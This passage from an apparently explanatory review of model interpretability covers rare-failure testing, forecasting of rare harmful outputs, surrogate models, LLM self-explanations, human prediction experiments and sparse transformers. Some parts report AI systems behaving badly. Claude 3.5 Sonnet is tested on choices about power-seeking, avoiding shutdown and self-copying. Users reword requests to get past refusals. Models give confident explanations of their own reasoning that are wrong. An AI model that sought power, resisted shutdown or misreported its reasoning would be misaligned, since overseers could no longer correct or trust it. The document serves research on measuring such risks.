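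*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. The theorem, like the argument from incompressibility, still allows lossy explanations, and some already exist. Scaling laws predict average loss without following any computation, and Simon and colleagues use this as part of their case for a general theory. The Clock networks learned a method that a person can state in a few lines, and for some random networks ARC's mechanistic estimates beat sampling. Wolfram's pockets of reducibility may be quite large, but only research on particular networks can show their size.

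Irreducibility matters most when a computation takes a huge number of steps. A language model does a fixed amount of work for each token, and running it on one prompt is easy, but there are far too many possible prompts to run them all.

### What a test without failures establishes

Testers can run a network only on a sample of inputs. Suppose that it fails with probability p on each random input, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still give a 5% chance of a clean test follows from

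(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step approximates ln(1 − p) as −p, which is accurate when p is small. After 10,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0003, or about one in 3,300.

That guarantee is useful for a spelling checker but poor for a model that could help someone make a weapon. If a behaviour occurs on average once in a million trials, testers have only about a 1% chance of seeing it in 10,000 trials (1 − 0.999999^10,000), but it would occur about a thousand times in a billion. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million.

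The formula applies to any network, and the tester doesn't need to know how the network works inside. But the trials have to resemble the inputs the network will later receive, and the tester has to be able to recognise a failure. A person can follow every step of the derivation, which is about chance and would be the same for a coin or a box of light bulbs.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test can give more information if it records how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000, a single answer would probably look safe, but the elicitation probability is 0.0001. Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers.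 For one specific answer, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives to each token.

Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and look at the ten highest scores in the test. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, statistical theory suggests that for large n

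Q(n) = (ln n + b)/a

with a positive constant a. The scores then lie on a straight line when plotted against ln n, and researchers can extend the line to larger numbers of queries. Put another way, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. With made-up numbers and a factor of two thirds, the forecast looks like this:

| One query in | Elicitation probability exceeds |
|---|---|
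| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

The first two rows could come from a test with 1,000 queries, and the last two are forecasts. Someone who read one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably see no failures, but a set of 100,000 queries would probably include one that produces a failure about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests, written by another model, for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample size and model, 72% were. The average error across these combinations was still 1.7 powers of ten, so the forecasts that missed must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on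 average. A simpler method of fitting a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores.

Small risks also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries had a one in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten.

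In a further test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, with system prompts that gave it various jobs and personalities. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The researchers warn that a model might behave differently outside multiple-choice questions.

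All the forecasts assume that later queries are of the same kind as those in the test, but users who want to get around a model's safety training will change their requests when the first ones fail. The largest forecasts also covered only about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while popular models receive billions.

Later work measures the probabilities with less compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers and then corrects for the steering, a technique called importance sampling. If steering makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using such estimates as inputs to the forecasts.

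A person can check such a forecast by redrawing the line. The forecast is a surveyable account of how risk grows with the number of queries, but it doesn't explain why one wording gets past the model's refusals and another doesn't.

### Simple models fitted to complicated ones

Another approach is to fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to the network's inputs and outputs. The surrogate might be a weighted sum or a short decision tree, which people can read even if they can't read the network.

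How well this works depends on the form of the surrogate. Suppose someone runs the clean distance network on random pairs of numbers, a and b, between 0 and 100 and fits a weighted sum plus a constant to its outputs. Raising either input increases the distance about as often as it reduces it, so the best weights are both zero. The surrogate gives about 33 for every pair and is typically off by about 24. Anyone who trusted it would conclude that neither input matters. A decision tree with one branch, "if a is larger, a − b; otherwise b − a", has no error.

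A surrogate can also imitate the network only near one input. The formula a − b fits perfectly near (20, 5), and b − a fits perfectly near (5, 20). LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs for many altered versions of one input, such as a photograph with some patches hidden. LIME exposed the wolf classifier's reliance on snow.

A surrogate gives an account of the network's outputs that a person can follow, but the network may reach those outputs differently. The surrogate's error is also known only for inputs like those used to fit or test it. Lillicrap and Kording add that attempts to convert even small networks for recognising handwritten digits into a form people could read had failed.

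Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are also stand-ins, fitted to a model's internal activity. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how much the features these tools find change when a sentence changes slightly. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence concerned growing a pathogen, but after one word was replaced with a synonym, they concerned workplace culture. With a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, only about 11 of the 20 strongest features remained after such swaps, averaged over the layers. With a transcoder on the same model, about 18 remained.

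Replacing a single word changed the underlying model's own prediction of the next token in 21% of cases, and a faithful stand-in should reflect those changes. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated an upper limit on how far a stand-in could differ from the model for any input within a small region around a sentence. Retraining one autoencoder to reduce this difference lowered the limit by about 90%, but they could still prove that a feature would survive rewording for only two or three of its 20 strongest features.

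### Language models as predictors

A language model can also serve as the stand-in. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then received only the description and new text, and predicted the neuron's activation for each token on a scale from 0 to 10. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

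Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4 for the words "trains from Paris to Lyon", and the description is "Paris". The simulation might give 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.875, even though the description misses Lyon. Only a little over 1,000 neurons reached 0.8 with any description. This study counted neurons above 0.7 as interpretable, and 1.7% of them qualified. At a correlation of 0.7, the simulation accounts for about half of the variation in a neuron's activations. Tigges and colleagues' 2026 simulation test is stricter because it measures how the simulated activations affect the model's predictions.

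Here the prediction comes with a plain English description, usually short enough to take in at once. But GPT-4 made the prediction, and it may have inferred more from the description than a person would, so the score measures how useful the description is to GPT-4.

In other work, models predict whole answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, such as whether they would choose a short-term or a long-term option. A second model learned to predict the first from examples of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, and it adjusted its predictions after further training changed its behaviour. This worked on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

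These predictions come without explanations. Finding out why a model predicts that it would choose an option is as hard as finding out why it chooses it. Asking the model does not settle the matter, because its answer can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, incorrectly described how it adds numbers.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) sought better descriptions by teaching models to say what a feature represents, what would happen if someone changed an internal activation, and which parts of the input had affected an answer. Models usually described themselves better than other models did, even when the other model was more capable. People can read these descriptions and test some of them by experiment. However, Li and colleagues took the correct answers for training from existing interpretability methods, so a model trained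 on a mislabelled feature will learn to repeat the mistake.

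## Experiments on whether people can predict a model from its explanation

GPT-4 could predict the activity of some neurons from a written description, but people may not be able to. Researchers test people by giving them an explanation of a model and, usually, measuring how accurately they predict its outputs. This measure is called simulatability, a term Lipton uses instead for whether a person can step through the model's calculations.

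### Pricing flats with a transparent model

The largest of these studies used a model that anyone can understand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 online participants to price flats in New York with the help of this formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the price it gave. Two more groups had a model that used eight properties of each flat, and only one of these groups saw its formula. The two models gave the same rounded price for almost every flat, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from the presentation.

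The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those with a model guessed its price for each flat, then saw the model's actual price and gave their own estimate. People who saw the short formula predicted the model much better than the other three groups, with an average error about 0.9 standard deviations lower. But they did not follow the model's prices more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-property model. They should have on ordinary flats, where copying the model's price would on average have been more accurate than adjusting it.

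The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, which is far too high, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than people who could not. The gap was small, about 0.19 standard deviations, which the published statistics imply was roughly $37,000. In a second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, the gap was 0.34 standard deviations. It disappeared in a third, where 1,000 people priced every flat themselves before they saw the model. In the last experiment, with 800 people, the gap returned only among participants who were not warned that the flat was unusual.

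Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula's details distracted people from the flat itself. People may also have anchored on their own predictions of the model's price. Those who saw the formula correctly predicted that the model would price the flat too high, and then stayed near that figure. Those who did not see it wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a lower, more accurate figure. But this anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the last experiment did not ask anyone to predict the model's price.

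The formula is short, anyone can check it, and it predicts the model's output exactly. Participants had this surveyable account on the screen, but many missed an error they could have worked out from it.

### Partial explanations and altered inputs

Most networks have no such formula, so people have to rely on partial explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations included LIME's weighted sums, "prototypes", which are known cases similar to the one in question, and a fifth kind that combined the other four.

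In the forward test, participants studied examples with explanations and then predicted the network's output for new inputs. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its output and an explanation, and predicted the output for an altered version of the input. All participants first took the test without explanations. The networks were wrong on half of the forward test cases, so participants could not succeed by just giving the correct answer for each input.

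Without explanations, participants predicted the model's output correctly 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points (with a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points). Prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 10 points, with a similar interval. No other kind of explanation had a clear effect. Even these two results may be due to chance, because Hase and Bansal made twenty comparisons, and about one would look significant even if no explanation helped.

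In one example, the network rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive but a version that began "A teary film" as negative. Participants had to predict the second rating, and only 7 of 13 predictions were right across all kinds of explanation. One method's explanation consisted of the single word "bittersweet", whose presence made a positive rating likely. Readers could not learn from this how the network would rate a review without the word.

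### Heatmaps and neurons in image models

For image classifiers, the usual explanation is a heatmap of the parts of the picture that affected the output. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and kept about 720 after screening. Each participant studied 15 pictures with the classifier's outputs, in three rounds of five. After each round, they predicted its output for seven new pictures, this time without heatmaps. These are the accuracies in the final round for two of the six heatmap methods:

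| Task | No heatmaps | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 63% | 84% | 78% |
| Leaves of two plant families | 79% | 82% | 86% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59% | 54% | 61% |

The husky classifier relied on the background, which a heatmap makes easy to spot. For the foxes, none of the six methods helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap shows which part of an image a classifier uses, but not which property of that part matters. If the heatmap highlights a fox's ears, the classifier might be using their shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike, but the evidence is limited because there were only three tasks.

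They also calculated a standard faithfulness score, which measures how much a classifier's confidence drops when the highlighted pixels are removed. The score did not predict which heatmaps would help people. If anything, heatmaps with higher scores helped slightly less.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested single units instead of whole classifiers. More than 1,900 people saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. Across 767 units in nine models, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger and more accurate models were no easier to predict than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

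The 80% applies only to the most extreme pictures. In two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and accuracy fell sharply. People can therefore recognise what activates a unit most and still be poor at predicting its response to pictures that activate it slightly less. Cammarata's retrained version of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) has much cleaner neurons and might do better on this test.

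### Explanations that a language model writes about itself

A chatbot can explain its own answers, and readers naturally use the explanations to guess what it will say next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but GPT-4 said it was not.

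Chen and colleagues measured a property they call counterfactual simulatability. Online workers read an explanation and inferred the model's answers to related yes-or-no questions, skipping any that the explanation did not settle. Precision, the share of inferences that matched the model's real answers, was 84% for explanations that GPT-4 wrote after answering and 81% for reasoning that it wrote before answering. Forcing a model to justify the answer it had not chosen reduced precision from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect bad explanations. But no group made predictions without an explanation, so it is unclear how much of the 84% was due to the explanations.

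In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, and sometimes misled people when they included a persuasive but irrelevant detail. Hong and Roth describe one participant who read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

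Current models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tests whether people can follow them. Participants see one step of a model's reasoning and four earlier steps, and have to pick the earlier step whose removal would change the later one. They also learn what the later step would change to. The paper concludes that people perceive the wrong narrative in these texts. The actual dependencies between steps may differ from those the text suggests, since it reads like an argument in which each step rests on the one before.

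### Language models as substitute participants

Experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Many researchers therefore ask a language model to make the predictions instead. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker automated judge by about 31 points and that of a stronger one by about 15. People's accuracy rose by only 2 points, although on a smaller set of questions. The judge and the people made the same prediction only about 60% of the time.

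Automated tests of newer models have produced conflicting results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own answers made judges 4 to 11 points more accurate at predicting the models, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two Qwen models with five judges, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8, and found no gain from the explanations. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weak judges but misled the strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The paper suggests that the results may differ because the two studies used different tasks.

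A judge may also be able to predict the model without the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used test cases on which the model was right half the time, so a judge that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. Judges given only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they reproduced at least 40% of the model's mistakes. Language models tend to fail on the same cases, which may not be the ones people fail on.

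Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tested an empty explanation that only named the predicted class, for example "surgeon". It beat every real method because the judge could use it to work out what the labels stood for. The researchers recommend including this explanation as a control, testing more of the model's mistakes and using several judges.

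*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a judge with the same architecture as the model it has to predict. The paper treats the judge's improvement as an estimate of how useful an explanation is to people, and cites earlier work that found the two correlated. But a judge this similar to the model may benefit from explanations that people can't use.

### Why people like explanations that do not help

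Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. The combined explanations were among the best rated, but they improved accuracy by only 0.3 points on incomes and 4 on reviews, neither clearly different from zero. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 points. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 between how plausible people thought an explanation was and how precise it was. Different raters' plausibility scores had a correlation of 0.39, so random ratings do not explain the lack of correlation with precision.

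An explanation can be plausible without helping readers predict the model, because readers judge plausibility by what they know about the world, but their predictions are right only if they match what the model does. For the wolf classifier, "it examines the muzzle and ears" sounds more sensible than "it looks for snow", but only a reader who believes the explanation about snow will predict the classifier's mistakes. Similarly, GPT-4's facts about pork in Morocco were correct, so a reader who checked them would have trusted the explanation more.

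Training may widen this gap. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, which rewards explanations that sound right. Chen and colleagues warn that more of this training may not make the explanations more precise. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says models' explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. It also notes that a model can give different answers, and different explanations, when someone repeats a question. If a model answers yes 80% of the time, even a reader who understands it perfectly can predict a single answer with only 80% accuracy.

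### Short tasks, lay participants and single decisions

An explanation that does poorly in these experiments might still be useful to someone with more time. Participants in Colin and colleagues' study spent five to eight minutes on the task, far less than a trained researcher needs for a single attribution graph. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned, because they could not look back at the examples while making predictions.

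Most participants also had no special knowledge of the subject. An estate agent, for example, might have noticed the third bathroom whether or not they saw the formula. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, instead tried to teach chess experts new concepts extracted from the chess program AlphaZero. None of the experiments with lay participants tested circuits or neuron labels from a language model, so they provide no direct evidence about whether people can use those.

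Even a good result shows only that people can predict the model on a narrow task. Most of these tests offer two possible answers, but a chatbot's replies are open-ended. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can then predict that the model's summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the summary's wording.

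The tests are also too small to reveal much about rare behaviour. Each of Colin and colleagues' participants predicted the model's output for 21 pictures. By the same calculation as for a test without failures, someone who got all 21 right could still mispredict 13% of similar pictures, and the test would not show how well they could predict the output for other kinds of pictures.

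## What accuracy is lost when a model must be readable

Developers can train a model that people can read, such as a formula for the price of a flat, instead of explaining an opaque one. The usual objection is that readable models predict less accurately. The loss in accuracy depends on the task, on which readable model developers choose, and on how carefully they tune it.

### Breiman and the pneumonia patients

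The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known case for opaque models in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He wrote that most statisticians assume a simple process produced their data and then estimate its parameters. Breiman preferred to treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases well. If a simple model predicts badly, its parameters may be easy to read, but they describe the model rather than the process that produced the data.

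Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Random forests, which combine the votes of many trees grown on random parts of the data, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He concluded that accuracy generally requires more complex methods.

An American project of the 1990s seemed to confirm this. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) reports that a neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for a weighted sum. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

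But a system that learned readable rules from the same data had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A model that sent these patients home on that basis would have put them in danger. The researchers could delete the rule from the readable system, but they could not tell what else the network had learned, so they decided not to use the network on patients.

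No test score would have revealed the problem. Hospitals had treated the test patients the same way as the training patients, so using asthma as a sign of low risk improved the measured accuracy.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. It also learned, wrongly, that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death, but doctors could see this error and remove it. Its AUC was about 0.86, compared with about 0.85 for a random forest.

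### How an additive model works

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values it reads off the curves. For a risk p, it usually predicts the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

Here b is a constant and f₁ is the curve for the first feature, such as age. In a made-up example, b is −2.0, and a patient's age adds 0.9, low blood pressure adds 0.4 and asthma adds −0.3. The sum is −1.0, which gives a risk of 27%. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the sum is −0.7 and the risk is 33%.

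The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used method of this kind, starts with flat curves. It goes through the features in turn, fitting a very small decision tree to each one to correct a little of the remaining error. After many rounds, all the trees for a feature such as age add up to one curve. The method can then add terms for a limited number of feature pairs. People read such a model from plots of the curves and heatmaps of the pair terms (*Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, 2025).

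The distance network shows why pair terms matter. If an additive model without them is fitted to the network's outputs, for inputs between 0 and 100, the best curve for each input is a shallow U, because a number near either end of the range tends to be farther from the other number. This model is typically off by 21, only slightly better than a plain weighted sum, which is off by 24. Adding one pair term can make the model exact, and the term's heatmap shows a valley along the line where the inputs are equal. If an outcome depended jointly on five features in this way, curves and heatmaps could not represent it.

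### The set of nearly equal models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. Rudin wrote that readable models often perform about as well as black boxes when the data are tables of meaningful features. In one of Rudin's examples, three short rules about a person's age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts use and whose maker keeps the formula secret.

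*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, says that a readable model need not be less accurate than a black box, even for images.

Rudin also gave a reason to expect readable models to do well, which starts from an observation of Breiman's. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting models may predict almost equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin's argument runs roughly as follows:

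1. When outcomes are noisy, many different models have nearly the best possible accuracy.
2. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a readable model.
3. It is therefore worth searching for one before settling for an opaque model.

The argument's first step, that many models can be about equally accurate, is plausible for many social and medical predictions. With 1,000 test cases, a measured accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, which leaves room for many models. But a large set of models need not include a readable one, and three rules are unlikely to be enough to recognise cats. The argument gives a reason to search for a readable model but does not guarantee that one exists.

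According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, additive models with similar accuracy can show very different curves for the same data, for instance when predicting demand for hired bicycles. Each set of curves describes its own model exactly, but a reader who treats one set as fact about cyclists may be misled, because another model with similar accuracy would have suggested something else.

### Additive models, boosted trees and pretrained networks

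Recent comparisons partly support Rudin. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability on tabular data, and recommend additive models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at yes-or-no predictions, so someone who tries only one readable method on such a task may blame readability for a loss of accuracy that another readable method would have avoided. But the study did not include opaque models, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring readability.

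TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, ranks both kinds together. Each method has an Elo rating, as in chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means winning about ten comparisons for every one lost, and that a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. A second measure, improvability, is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than that of the method in question, averaged over the datasets. These are results from the leaderboard that Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published in October:

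| Method | Readable? | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and combined | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes | 861 | 988 | 33.8% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,192 | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost | No | 1,209 | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| LightGBM | No | 1,184 | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | No | 1,361 | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | – | 4.4% |

"Tuned and combined" means that the testers searched for good settings and merged several versions of a model. Improvability is given for the tuned and combined version of each model except Kumo-Tabular. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are boosted trees, which add up the predictions of hundreds of trees, each of which can use many features.

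Much of the disagreement about the trade-off can come from whether the models being compared are tuned. With default settings, the EBM is level with LightGBM and just behind XGBoost. After tuning and combining models, LightGBM should beat the EBM in about 71% of comparisons. Comparing a default EBM with a tuned LightGBM would therefore exaggerate the gap, and the reverse comparison would hide it. Anyone who uses a linear model to represent all readable models will also find a far larger loss.

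Kumo-Tabular is a pretrained tabular network, a type that has overtaken boosted trees. It leads the EBM by 703 points, which corresponds to winning 98% of comparisons. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the top entry in its main table, also a neural network, led the EBM by 277 points. The order at the top still changes quickly. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a leaderboard from November on which a version of another network, LimiX-2, was 27 points ahead of Kumo-Tabular. CatBoost's rating has hardly changed, and was 1,394 in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), from September. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) still says that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tables, which is no longer true of the best networks.

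An Elo rating exaggerates small but consistent differences. If Kumo-Tabular had an AUC of 0.90 on some task, the average improvabilities suggest about 0.885 for boosted trees and 0.88 for the EBM. These are rough estimates because the datasets vary widely. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a gap of similar size between another pretrained network, TabPFN, and XGBoost, with average scores of 0.854 and 0.828 over 49 classification datasets.

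The gap also appears in fields where people strongly want reasons for decisions. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that the TabPFN-3 network outperformed CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets at predicting which borrowers would default.

Pretrained tabular networks are opaque in an unusual way, because their weights don't store what they learn from a user's data. Cheng and colleagues describe networks that developers train once on a vast number of artificial tables. A user then gives the network a table of past cases with known outcomes, along with new cases, and it predicts the missing outcomes without changing its weights. If the network was trained only on artificial tables, its weights contain nothing about pneumonia, and anything it learned about asthma from a hospital's table would exist only in its activations while it processed that table.

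A partial account may be possible. Cheng and colleagues report that, in the mechanistic study, quite different designs of these networks all based their predictions on fairly simple measures of similarity between cases. A doctor could ask which past patients counted as similar, but could not yet read a rule about asthma from the network.

The gap may be smaller in tests that resemble actual use. BeyondArena, another benchmark, includes tests on later time periods and on groups that were not in the training data. On its 98 classification datasets, Kumo-Tabular leads tuned linear models by 457 points, compared with 969 on TabArena. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so these conditions may explain only part of the difference. Neither benchmark measures the benefit of being able to correct a model before using it, which mattered in the pneumonia case. Being able to read a model doesn't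 guarantee that people will correct it. In the flat-pricing experiments, people overlooked an error in a formula they could see.

### Transformers with most weights at zero

Language is much harder to fit into an additive model, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. Researchers have instead tried to make the transformer itself easier to read. Inserting a sparse autoencoder into a finished model lowers its performance considerably. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training, forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero so that each neuron has only a few connections for a person to follow.

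Training starts with an ordinary, dense transformer. After each step of gradient descent, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand remains nonzero. The program also limits activations, so that about one in four is nonzero wherever it applies this limit. The models were trained on Python code.

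To test whether the models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still gave the right answer a typical probability of about 86%. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

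One circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. A neuron in the first layer detects that a quotation has opened, and a second records which kind of mark opened it. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies the kind of mark to the end.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens, which is above the threshold, but only 0.05 over 40 tokens. The model should therefore make mistakes on long lists. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the complete sparse model, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Their surveyable account of the circuit let them predict an error nobody had seen, but they chose the circuits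 they studied in detail because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, in training and in use. By the Chinchilla scaling law, 100 times the computation would lower a billion-parameter model's loss from 2.53 to 2.13. Hardware is one reason sparse models need so much more. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion otherwise, and a sparse model's scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues expect that no hardware could make scattered weights as efficient as solid blocks.

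Larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to read than smaller ones, so the trade-off between accuracy and readability is not fixed. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters for each token. In a review a year later, Barez and colleagues still describe that limit as a challenge.

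To link the two kinds of model, the team also trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's record of the opening quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with the other kind of mark. A second experiment of this kind had a weaker effect.

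### Small circuits that mislead

A smaller circuit may not be a better explanation. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found circuits even for a task the model had never learned. The task was to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough to do this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".

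In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The correct pronoun depends on the first person's gender. The search for a circuit used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender worked just as well. The search often returned a circuit that relied on this shortcut alone. When both people have the same gender, that circuit is always wrong, while the complete model was right 81% of the time. A reader of the circuit would have predicted failures that don't happen. The replication attributes this to the search method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

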